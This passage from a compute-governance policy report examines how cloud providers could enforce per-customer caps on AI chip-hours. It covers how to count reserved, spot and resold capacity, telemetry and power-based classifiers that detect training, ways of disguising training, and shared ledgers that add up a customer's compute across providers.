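### Booked, allocated or busy

The provider has to choose which hours to charge. Suppose that a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for 30 days, keeps machines running on them for 20 days, and has the chips computing for 80 percent of that time. The three possible rules give quite different totals:

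| Hours the provider charges | Chip-hours | Share of the example customer's yearly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Booked: the whole reservation | 720,000 | 26% |
| Allocated: while machines are running | 480,000 | 17% |
| Busy: while chips are computing | 384,000 | 14% |

To count only busy hours toward a customer's cap, which sounds like the fairest method, the provider would need readings from inside the customer's machines. On bare metal, the customer controls the software that produces those readings and would have a reason to underreport use. The two sides could also disagree about whether a chip is idle while it waits for data from another chip or holds a model in memory for the next request. SF Compute, a marketplace where customers can resell their reservations, warns sellers that low GPU use does not mean a machine is spare, because it may contain data or be needed for a later job.

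Counting allocated hours avoids this problem, since the provider knows when each machine starts and stops, but it makes hoarding possible. The example customer could reserve 4,000 H100s for a year, run them for 29 days and leave them idle for the other 336. At $5 per chip-hour, the reservation would cost $175 million. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not one that wanted to keep chips from its competitors.

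Some providers are making it cheaper to leave reserved chips idle. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is testing "Flex Reservations", in which the customer pays a low fee to hold chips and a further fee while using them. Caps could also distinguish between holding and using chips, with booked chips counting toward the capacity cap and only running chips counting toward the cumulative cap. But the example customer would then have 4,000 chips available to it all year, and only the provider's software would prevent it from using more than 12 times its allowance.

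Counting booked hours against the cap is the safest default. The provider can check the contract before handing over any chips, and customers are unlikely to hoard chips if idle ones count toward their cap. However, a careful customer may reserve too little and then find no on-demand machines when it needs them. To reduce this problem, the provider could let customers return hours that have not started, and restore those hours to their allowance as soon as other customers can book the chips.

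The provider can get booked and allocated hours from records it already keeps. AWS charges for a reservation whether or not the customer runs machines in it, and lists the unused part separately on the bill, according to AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*. The provider should count these idle hours against the reservation's owner, even if another account pays for them. Since October 2024, a company that shares a reservation among its accounts has been able to choose which of them pays for the unused part, as AWS's *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2024) announced. If the provider copied the bill into its ledger and one of those accounts belonged to a separate company, the customer could move its idle hours to that company's ledger.

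### Testing a reservation before signing

Because a year-long reservation for 4,000 H100s would satisfy the capacity cap but far exceed the cumulative cap, the provider has to test each reservation against both before signing. For a reservation of *n* H100-equivalents, the tests are:

- At every moment of the term, chips already booked + *n* ≤ the capacity cap.
- In every 365-day period that overlaps the term, hours used + hours already booked + hours in the new reservation ≤ the cumulative cap.

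A customer that wants the same number of chips all year can reserve about 320, whether it signs for one year or three.

A small request can fail the second test. Suppose a customer has booked 2,000 H100s for 28 days in March and 4,000 for 14 days in July, which together use 2.69 million chip-hours. If the customer then asks for 500 H100s for 14 days in September, the provider has to refuse, even though the customer will hold nothing else that month. The customer could have the 500 chips for about ten days.

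Providers' own limits on short reservations would not enforce the allowance. AWS's limit of 256 machines allows 2,048 H100s, which would use 8.9 million chip-hours over the longest block of 26 weeks, more than three times the allowance. Google's limit of 80 machines is lower, at 640 chips. Booking 640 H100s for 90 days would use about half the allowance, but booking as many B200s, which the ledger weights at 2.28, for the same period would exceed it.

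The first test needs each reservation's start and end dates, so that chips count only for the period they are booked. AWS counts a reservation toward the customer's quota while it is still assessing the request, which may be weeks before the start date. If a provider did this under a cap, a customer that had booked its full cap of 4,000 chips for June could not use any in March.

### Why spot chips need the same count

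A spot H100 performs as many operations per second as a reserved one. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the average spot discount at 71.5 percent, so a customer gets 3.5 times as many chip-hours for the same money. Price therefore limits spot use less, and a cap that excluded spot capacity would lose much of its effect.

Existing spot quotas are a poor substitute for a per-customer cap. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* says that each account has a separate quota in each region, and that AWS raises it automatically as the customer uses more. At Google, spot machines count against the standard quota in a region until Google grants the customer a preemptible quota there. A customer with room for 2,000 GPUs under each quota can then hold 4,000.

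*SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also shows that customers can get fairly steady computing power from spot chips by moving among regions. The researchers recorded when a group of 16 H100s was available in each of 13 Google Cloud locations, counting the whole group as lost whenever Google would have reclaimed one chip. The median time before a loss ranged from under an hour in one location to over 20 hours in another. But Google rarely reclaimed chips in several locations at once, so with six regions, spot capacity was available somewhere nearly 99 percent of the time.

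Their system takes advantage of this by saving a job's progress, copying it to another region and restarting there. It switches to on-demand machines if the job might otherwise miss its deadline. In tests on AWS, the researchers fine-tuned language models on groups of four or eight chips. Every job finished on time, and the alternatives cost between 1.25 and 3.96 times as much.

Moving a job is cheap. For a model with 14 billion parameters, Li and colleagues estimate that copying 500 gigabytes of checkpoints costs about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States. Restarting takes 5 to 10 minutes. If a group of chips lasts for L minutes and the restart takes d minutes, the job makes progress for this share of the time:

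useful share = (L − d) ÷ L

If restarting takes 10 minutes, a spot job runs for 83 percent of the time when it keeps its chips for an hour, and 99 percent when it keeps them for 20 hours. The job also loses any work since the last checkpoint. A regulator could count spot hours at slightly less than their full value to allow for these losses, but counting them in full is simpler and not very unfair.

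These experiments were tiny compared with the example customer's 4,000 chips, and large training runs would be much harder. If a run used 500 eight-chip servers, and each had a 1 percent chance of being reclaimed in any hour, it would lose a server every 12 minutes on average. With 10-minute restarts, it would hardly make any progress. *Spotlight* adds that spot chips are usually spread over many servers with slow links between them, which makes them poorly suited to training that requires constant communication.

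Spot chips are better suited to part of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. Separate chips can produce the attempts with little communication between them. *RLBoost* (2025) used this split in experiments on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One or two reserved servers with eight H100s each updated the model, while spot machines with two H100s each produced the attempts. To make the tests repeatable, *RLBoost* ran them on on-demand machines and copied the interruptions from a record of real spot use. A developer that had used up its allowance of reserved chips could do the same with uncounted spot chips, and put much more compute into its model than the cap was meant to allow.

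### The case for treating spot more lightly

There are still good reasons not to treat spot chips exactly like reserved ones. Spot chips would otherwise be idle, so refusing them to a customer wastes computing power that could have gone to medical research or climate models. They are also the easiest to take back, because spot customers have already agreed to lose their machines with almost no warning, and Google and Microsoft promise them no particular level of service. A reserved customer has a contract, perhaps for years, and may need two hours to save its work. If a regulator found that a customer was doing something dangerous, the provider could cut off its spot chips within minutes without breaking a contract.

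This argument works better for the capacity cap than for the cumulative cap. The capacity cap slows a customer down so that someone has time to notice a problem, and fast withdrawal also helps with that. But withdrawal does not undo the computation already done, since a customer that loses its spot chips can continue from its last checkpoint on other chips.

A reasonable compromise would let customers exceed the capacity cap with spot chips while counting every hour in the ledger. If the example customer could hold 1,000 extra spot H100s, it would still be limited to 2.81 million chip-hours a year. It could reach that total in 23 days instead of 29, giving the regulator about six fewer days of warning.

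The rule would have to define spot carefully, because providers could otherwise relabel ordinary rentals as spot. Google's "preemptible" quota already covers flex-start, which runs for up to seven days and which Google does not preempt, according to Google Cloud's comparison of purchase options. A regulator could grant the extra allowance only for chips that the provider can reclaim within five minutes, for any reason and without compensation.

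The provider can also reclaim spot chips to make room for other purchases. Suppose the customer has a strict limit of 4,000 chips and holds 2,500 reserved and 1,500 spot, and a reservation for another 600 is about to start. The provider can reclaim 600 spot chips first. It could record spot use in the ledger an hour at a time, since neither side knows how long the customer will keep the machines.

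### Reselling a reservation

Customers who have booked too much capacity may want to sell the excess. AWS lets them share a capacity reservation with another account but not transfer it, and they cannot split a Capacity Block. SF Compute, by contrast, is designed for resale. Its guide for sellers gives the example of a customer that has a server for 12 hours and sells the middle six, saving its work before the gap and starting new machines afterward. SF Compute says its customers recover an average of 25 percent of what they paid for compute through resale.

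Resale makes booked charging less burdensome, because a customer can recover part of its allowance as well as its money. The provider has to treat each sale as a new reservation by the buyer and run both tests again. It should then stop the seller's machines and transfer only the hours that have not started. For example, if a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for 90 days and sells the last 60, 720,000 chip-hours would stay on its ledger and the other 1.44 million would move to the buyer's. If the buyer is an affiliate, the group's total stays the same. A customer that privately lends its machines to another company would get no credit, which gives it a reason to sell through the provider.

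Compute that a customer lists for resale should count toward the cap until someone buys it. SF Compute's *Development priorities* lists a feature, still in public preview, that lets customers buy beyond their compute limit by putting the compute up for sale. If a legal cap worked this way, a customer could hold any number of chips by offering them at a price nobody would pay.

### Contracts signed before the cap

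When a cap takes effect, some customers will already have contracts that exceed it. Letting these contracts run until they expire would be simplest, and would protect providers that relied on them when borrowing money to build data centers. But a customer that had just reserved 4,000 H100s for three years would receive 105 million chip-hours, or 37 yearly allowances. At 40 percent utilization, the customer could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 frontier models. An exemption would also lead developers to hurry to sign long contracts before the cap began, so it should cover only contracts signed before the government announced the rule.

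A short deadline is safer. Under the US export rule of November 2026, data centers that were already providing large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even 90 days is long under the example cap, since 4,000 H100s would use three yearly allowances in that time.

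The regulator could discourage customers from using the whole period by counting those hours in the ledger. A customer that kept all 4,000 chips until the deadline would then get no more for about 11 months, while one that reduced its use early would wait less. Hours from before the rule took effect should not count, because the customer had no chance to save them.

Instead of ending the contract, the provider could reduce the 4,000 chips to 320 for the rest of the term and rent the others to someone else. The law would need to release the customer from paying for chips it could no longer have, since some reservations, such as Google's large ones, cannot be canceled once they are under way. Resale might cover part of the loss, but probably less than usual, because every large customer would be selling at the same time and the cap would limit how much each buyer could take.

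## What a provider can bound without seeing the work

The ledger counts an hour in which a customer's chips sit idle the same as an hour of frontier training, so the provider only has to know how much compute the customer could have used. Finding out what the customer used the compute for is much harder, and a regulator has to do that only under some kinds of cap.

### The upper bound

Heim and Egan noted that a provider can use billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done (chips × peak speed × hours). Heim and colleagues add that no single job can have used more than this total.

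The true amount can be far lower. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. They say that about 50 percent is common in training. If the example customer uses its whole yearly allowance of 2.81 million H100-hours, it may have done any of these amounts of computation:

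| Utilization | FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic | FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the upper bound) | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 90% | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |

The bill is the same in every case. The right-hand column is for 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Its predecessor, the A100, has the same ratio, with peaks of 312 trillion 16-bit and 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia figures in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). A provider that does not know which arithmetic the customer used has to take 2 × 10^25 operations as the upper bound, five times what a customer does at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

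The bound is therefore better evidence that a customer obeyed a compute limit than that the customer broke one. Suppose a law bans training runs above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer with a bound of 4 × 10^24 FLOP cannot have broken it. A customer with a bound of 10^25 FLOP may have trained one illegal model, trained ten small legal ones, or spent the year running a chatbot.

Counting each customer's usage at the bound is still fair if the count only decides who gets more chips. An H100-hour then uses the same amount of every customer's allowance, customers know that amount in advance, and the regulator can make the allowance larger to reflect typical utilization. The method is harder on customers whose work cannot use the chips fully. If a company that has to answer its users quickly reaches 10 percent utilization and a training lab reaches 40 percent, the company gets a quarter as much computation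 from the same allowance. The bound would be a poor basis for a fine, because it is not evidence that the customer did that much computation.

### Four layers of data

Heim and colleagues sort the technical data a provider could use into four layers, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with providers.

| Layer | What it reveals | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
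|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: type of hardware, hours of use | The upper bound, and whether a large training run was possible | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster: power use, traffic between servers | Which servers work together, and roughly how hard | Yes, to keep the service running | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node (one server): how busy the chips and their memory are | A closer estimate of the computation, and clues to its type | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
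| Workload: code, data, training settings | What the customer is doing | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A provider can learn more from the lower layers, but they depend more on software that the customer controls. To cap all compute, the provider needs only the billing layer, which is the most reliable.

The cluster and node layers let a provider estimate how much computation the chips did rather than how much they could have done. Chips contain counters that record the number of instructions executed, and memory traffic gives another estimate. Power is a rougher guide. A busy chip draws far more than an idle one, but Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to computation. Baker and colleagues explain that it also depends on bit length, data movement and cooling, so the same power reading can correspond to different amounts of work.

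Even a perfect count of operations would overstate the training that went into a model. Some operations will have gone to other jobs. Developers also often make chips repeat calculations during training because that can be quicker than fetching stored results. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish "hardware FLOP", which include the repeats, from "model FLOP", which exclude them.

### Matching chip-hours to declared work

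Heim and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for estimating how much compute a customer has consumed. Baker and colleagues go a step further and compare that amount with the work the customer has declared. In the simplest version of their method, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

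Suppose the example customer uses up its allowance and declares a single training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If the provider assumes 50 percent utilization, the run accounts for 2.25 million chip-hours and leaves 560,000 unexplained. The customer may have needed those hours for the declared run because it reached only 40 percent utilization, or it may have reached 50 percent and used them for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. Its bill would be the same in both cases. If the provider assumed 40 percent instead, the declared run would account for all the chip-hours, whether or not there was a secret run.

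Baker and colleagues would rather assume a high utilization, even if that errs on the side of suspicion. To avoid accusing honest customers, they suggest basing the assumption on what developers can achieve in practice and giving technical help to those who fall short. The per-model totals discussed earlier would need this kind of check because customers would declare them, but the yearly cap does not, since customers never have to explain their hours.

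### Why a cap on training needs more information

A cap on all compute would restrict popular services, so a regulator may want to cap only training. The provider would then have to find out which chip-hours went to training. If the example customer could pass off its training as inference, it could run 4,000 H100s all year and train with 35 million chip-hours instead of 2.81 million.

Heim and colleagues call sorting jobs by type *workload classification* and consider it "likely feasible" for large training and inference jobs. A provider could start with the hardware, because a customer that asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network probably wants to train a model. It could then check whether the chips are about equally busy throughout the job, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet, as they do in a large training run. Interviews with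 six providers suggested that many already collect such data to improve their services.

In one proposed process, the provider first records sample jobs on each of its large hardware configurations and uses them to build a classifier. It then asks customers to declare what they are running, compares the declarations with the classifier's output and investigates the doubtful cases.

The evidence in 2024 was encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputing center at MIT distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would vary more. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

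### Experiments on telling training from inference

More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected directly from readings that Nvidia chips already provide. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy.

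It also mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. Suppose a customer serves its users on 4,000 H100s all year. If the provider wrongly counted 3 percent of those 35 million chip-hours as training, the customer would lose more than a third of an allowance of 2.81 million chip-hours. Longer recordings would help if the errors were random, but if a particular service resembled training, the provider would misjudge it every day.

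Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 chip by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks in 930 five-second samples. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights. The chip draws less power during this step than during the rest of the training cycle, probably because memory speed limits the step.

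Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect training, since putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of inference workloads.

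These results come entirely from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. The simulation gave the main job 90 percent of the site's AI power, whereas the example customer would hold only a fifth of the GPUs in a cloud data center with 20,000 H100s, so the provider would do better to meter each customer's racks. The false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, and a day has 288 of them. A provider that reacted to each recording separately would get almost three false alarms a day from an innocent customer, so it should combine many recordings before acting.

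### Disguised training

All three studies found that customers can disguise training to some extent, and that they lose performance by doing so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is pessimistic about such detection methods, on the grounds that a developer could evade many of them without losing much performance, for instance by accepting training that was 20 percent slower. Gargiulo and Kulp tried disguises that slowed training more, by 28 to 69 percent, though they tested them on only one chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguise against their method greatly increased the compute needed to train a small model.

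Whether those losses deter customers from disguising their training depends on what the cap covers. Under a cap on all compute, a customer has no reason to disguise its training, and the wasted hours would come out of its allowance. A loss of 28 to 69 percent would cut the example customer's output from 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year to between 1.2 and 2.9 × 10^24. Under a cap on training alone, a customer that disguised its training all year would do almost four times as much training as an honest customer, even with a 69 percent loss.

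Even with a perfect classifier, the regulator would still have to define what counts as training. For example, a model's attempts during reinforcement learning are inference, but they are produced to improve the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as developers put more compute into inference and methods of adapting finished models improve. To avoid restricting companies with many users, a regulator could instead give them a larger allowance for all compute, but those companies could then use the extra hours for training.

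### Shavit's proposal for recording training

Instead of guessing from power or traffic, inspectors could check records of the training itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, saw no straightforward way to tell training from other jobs at the time and proposed a system with three parts:

1. *Snapshots.* Software built into each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
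2. *Transcripts.* The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. *Chip tracking.* Governments follow chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the snapshots on them. A sample can be enough because a large run leaves traces on many chips. If a secret run used 500 of a site's 20,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of those 500.

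This would give a regulator much better evidence than a bill does, including which model the customer trained. But it requires secure software on every chip and developers who keep detailed records, and inspectors would mostly discover a forbidden run after it had begun. A provider can start counting chip-hours without that software or those records. The two methods would work well together, since the cap would limit how much computing a customer could do before the next inspection.

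### Encrypted computing

Some customers do not want even their provider to see their work. *Confidential computing* uses security features in the processors to encrypt a customer's code and data while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the encryption protects data and model weights in the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. The provider can run the job but cannot read or alter it. The paper found that inference ran almost as fast with encryption as without, after some changes to software and settings.

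Encryption hardly affects a cap on all compute. The provider still assigns the chips and knows when the customer returns them. It can also measure how much power the servers draw and how much data passes between them, even if it cannot read the data. It can no longer inspect the workload layer, but providers normally do that only with the customer's permission or a legal order. Privacy law may restrict inspection of the other layers too, as discussed in a later section.

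The same technology could make a separate allowance for inference more practical. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use it to prove a chosen fact about a job, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. The provider could count every hour against the main allowance unless the customer proved that the chips had run only approved software for serving a finished model. That would put the burden of proof on the customer, who knows what the job is. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use by 2024, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training.

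### Bare-metal rental

A bare-metal customer controls the software that reports how busy its chips are, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such a customer could make up readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need a tamper-proof way to read the counters, a digital signature on each reading, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. Without these safeguards, the 98.2 percent accuracy is little guide to how well the method would work on bare metal.

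The provider can still count the servers and measure their electricity use. If it runs the network, it can also see which servers exchange data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes software that uses this traffic to find faults in training jobs when the provider knows only which machines each customer has rented. The software puts any two chips that exchange data in the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because the network switches cannot detect traffic inside a server.

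The software identified 19 separate training jobs from one minute of traffic among 2,880 chips, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running the jobs. In a test on a 1,024-chip job, it also reconstructed the timing of training steps with an error of at most 0.3 percent. These users were not trying to hide anything, and the researchers did not test whether the software could tell training from inference.

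The grouping can lower the upper bound on the compute used in a single run. If the example customer's 4,000 chips form two groups of 2,000 that never exchange data, the bound for one run falls from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because each group can do at most half of the work. The provider would have to watch the traffic continuously, because two groups could train copies of one model and combine the results occasionally. A customer that leases a whole building and manages its own network could prevent this monitoring, and the provider could then only count chips and measure power.

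### Services sold by the token

Many customers send text to a finished model instead of renting chips. They pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. One chip may serve many customers at once, so their bills don't include chip-hours. Heim and colleagues do not count these model services as compute providers, but say that similar oversight could help if governments wanted to regulate them.

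The service can still estimate each customer's compute. A standard approximation is that a model performs two operations per token for each parameter it uses, a parameter being one of the numbers that make up its weights:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens

If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, a customer that buys a trillion tokens uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, this would take about 560,000 H100-hours, a fifth of the example customer's allowance. At 40 percent, it would take 140,000. The service's operator knows the utilization, so it can estimate the H100-hours more accurately than an outsider could.

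For the reasons given earlier, these hours should still count as usage by the company that runs the service. If a regulator also worried about what one customer could do with a huge number of AI agents, it could limit tokens directly, using the kinds of quotas that services already have.

Some services also let a customer submit data and train a private copy of the model on it. The service runs the training software, so it knows what the job is without a classifier. The calculation needed to learn from a token takes about twice as much compute as first processing it, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. Training the same 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4,200 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization.

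The service should count all 4,200 hours against the customer's allowance. If it divided the operations by the chip's peak speed instead, it would count only about 1,700 hours, and the customer would get two and a half times as much training from its allowance as a customer that rented chips. The service would then subtract the 4,200 hours from its own ledger so that they aren't counted twice.

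## Compute from other providers or owned chips

Even an accurate ledger covers only one provider's sales. If five providers each apply the example customer's limits, the customer can rent 4,000 H100s from each, or 20,000 in all, and receive 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year at peak speed. At 40 percent utilization, it would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times what the regulator expected, without exceeding any provider's limits.

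A customer that rents from several providers to avoid the cap is structuring its purchases. But large AI developers already rent from many providers for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator can't treat the practice as suspicious in itself.

### How many suppliers developers use

OpenAI has at least five compute suppliers. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports estimates by the brokerage Bernstein for four of OpenAI's contracts (杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The fifth supplier is TensorWave, which rents out AMD chips, as Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*.

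*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers and also disclosed deals with SpaceX. The technology analyst Patience adds two smaller suppliers, Lambda and Nscale. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also lists CoreWeave and is the source of the figures for Google and Amazon below.

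| Developer | Supplier | Reported size of the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion |
| | Microsoft | About $250 billion |
| | Amazon | About $138 billion |
| | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |
| | TensorWave | 457 megawatts for six years |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion |
| | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion |
| | Amazon | At least $110 billion |
| | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion |
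| | Lambda | $34.9 billion |

Some of this capacity may never exist. Anthropic may end the Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline, and as much as the full Nscale amount depends on financing that nobody has secured yet. Oracle, however, says its OpenAI contract is fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

One contract can be far larger than the example cap. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites. At $5 per chip-hour, that would buy about 250 million chip-hours a month, or 89 of the example customer's yearly allowances. Anthropic's deal with Akamai is for work on ordinary processors, according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*, so a cap on accelerators would not count it.

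Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to different providers' chips. A developer with software like this could quickly move work to any provider whose cap it had not reached.

### Four ways to add up a customer's compute

| Remedy | Who learns what | How fast it reacts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer declarations | Each provider learns what the customer rents elsewhere | At once, if the customer is honest | Customers can lie |
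| One ledger kept by the regulator | The regulator learns everything; providers learn whether they may sell | In seconds or months, depending on how providers report | One target for hackers |
| One allowance that the customer divides | The regulator learns the division; each provider learns its own share | At once | Moving a share takes time |
| Private set intersection | Two providers learn which customers they share | Whenever they compare lists | It gives no totals |

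With declarations, the customer tells each provider how much compute it holds elsewhere, and the provider subtracts that amount from the caps. A customer with 1,500 H100s at one provider could rent 2,500 from another. The provider has little information to check the declared amount against. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, including investments. Both sides named only four of them. SpaceX calls Anthropic "Customer B" in its quarterly report.

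Honest declarations could also help a customer's competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own AI products, may learn about its compute needs and use that knowledge in their strategies. The customer could send its declarations to the regulator instead, but the regulator would still need the providers' records to check them.

Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures from US providers every six months on how much compute they were contracting to each region. They thought that sending the information only to the government could reduce antitrust problems. A shared ledger for enforcing a cap would need figures for each customer, and much more often. With 4,000 chips at each of five providers, the example customer would use 480,000 chip-hours a day and pass its yearly allowance in under six days, so even weekly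 reports would come too late.

The regulator could instead require providers to consult a live ledger before renting out chips. The ledger would run the check that a provider runs on its own sales, but against the parent company's totals across all providers. Providers would learn only whether they could go ahead. A provider could still work out what its rivals were selling by submitting fake requests of different sizes and seeing which failed. To prevent this, each request should carry the customer's digital signature. A ledger outage would stop new rentals everywhere, though chips already in use could keep running until their approved hours ran out.

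The regulator could give each customer one allowance and let the customer divide it among providers. The example customer might assign 2,000 chips to provider A, 1,500 to B and 500 to C, and divide its 2.81 million chip-hours however it liked. The regulator would sign a certificate for each share, naming the provider so that the customer could not use the same certificate with another one. Each provider could then enforce its share without contacting anyone.

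To move 500 chips from A to B, the customer would first return them to A. The regulator would lower A's limit to 1,500, wait for A to confirm the change, and only then raise B's to 2,000. Unused hours could move the same way, but used hours would stay on A's ledger for 365 days, so the customer's total across all providers could never exceed the cap.

This is probably the best of the four. It needs no live connection, and the regulator would decide once who counts as a customer instead of relying on five providers to reach the same answer. A shell company could no longer look for the provider with the weakest checks. Very small customers could do without certificates. If the exemption were 40 chips at each provider, a customer could gain at most 200 chips from five providers, or 5 percent of the cap. The regulator would still need regular reports from providers to find any selling without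 certificates.

**Private set intersection.** This is a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They could not simply exchange scrambled names, because a provider could scramble the name of every known AI company and look for matches. In one common version, each provider converts a customer's registration number into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power, *a* for provider A and *b* for provider B. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list. If both have the same customer, the results match, because

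(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which recovering *a* or *b* is impractical.

Heim and Egan suggest this method for finding customers who are close to a threshold at one provider and also use a lot of compute elsewhere. To enforce a cap, the providers would have to include much smaller customers. If they compared only customers above 80 percent of the cap, a customer that held 79 percent at each of five providers would have 15,800 chips and would not appear on any list. A match also does not show how much the customer rents in total, so the providers would have to report the match to the regulator or use a more complicated method that adds up encrypted figures. Providers would learn almost nothing from a match for a developer as prominent as OpenAI, whose contracts are in the news.

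Sharing even this much may be legally risky. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict information-sharing between competitors. They are still hopeful, because US agencies have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cybersecurity threats would probably not raise antitrust concerns. Congress could also pass a law protecting a compute scheme.

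### Compute that no cloud ledger covers

A customer may also have chips that it does not rent from any cloud provider within the regulator's reach.

| Source of compute | Why the cloud ledger misses it | Control that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the customer owns | Nobody sells it chip-hours | A registry of chips and their owners |
| Owned chips in rented space | The landlord bills for space and power | A duty on landlords to report large installations |
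| Small unlicensed clusters | They are too small to need a license | The registry, location checks and whistleblowers |
| Providers abroad | They do not answer to the regulator | International agreements and conditions on chip exports |

Developers may come to rely more on such arrangements. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for an initiative called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will obtain the sites and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion over five years, Forlini reports. The law should therefore define a provider as anyone who leases out accelerators, even if they don't call themselves a cloud company.

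The regulator also has to decide whether owned chips count toward a customer's allowance. If they do not, the cap restricts only developers that rent, and gives them a reason to buy. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents proposed by Scher and colleagues would not cap a company's total, because it applies to each cluster and one company could own several. To count owned chips, the regulator would need to know each customer's total and subtract it from that customer's cloud allowance.

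In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers chip registries one of the strongest controls. Owners would have to report which chips they have, every transfer, and every chip they take out of service. Location checks could then test the registry. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

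If a chip replies within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the server. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong. These location checks work only if manufacturers build the feature into most AI chips, so they would be slow to cover chips already in use. To find those, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

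Providers abroad are mainly a diplomatic problem. Heim and Egan worried that strict American rules would make US companies lose customers and move their overseas data centers into foreign ownership. They suggest first seeking common rules with places that have a lot of data center capacity, such as the EU, Japan and Singapore, and threatening to withhold chips only if that fails. Under a divided allowance, a foreign provider could join by agreeing to honor the certificates, and governments could make that a condition of buying chips.

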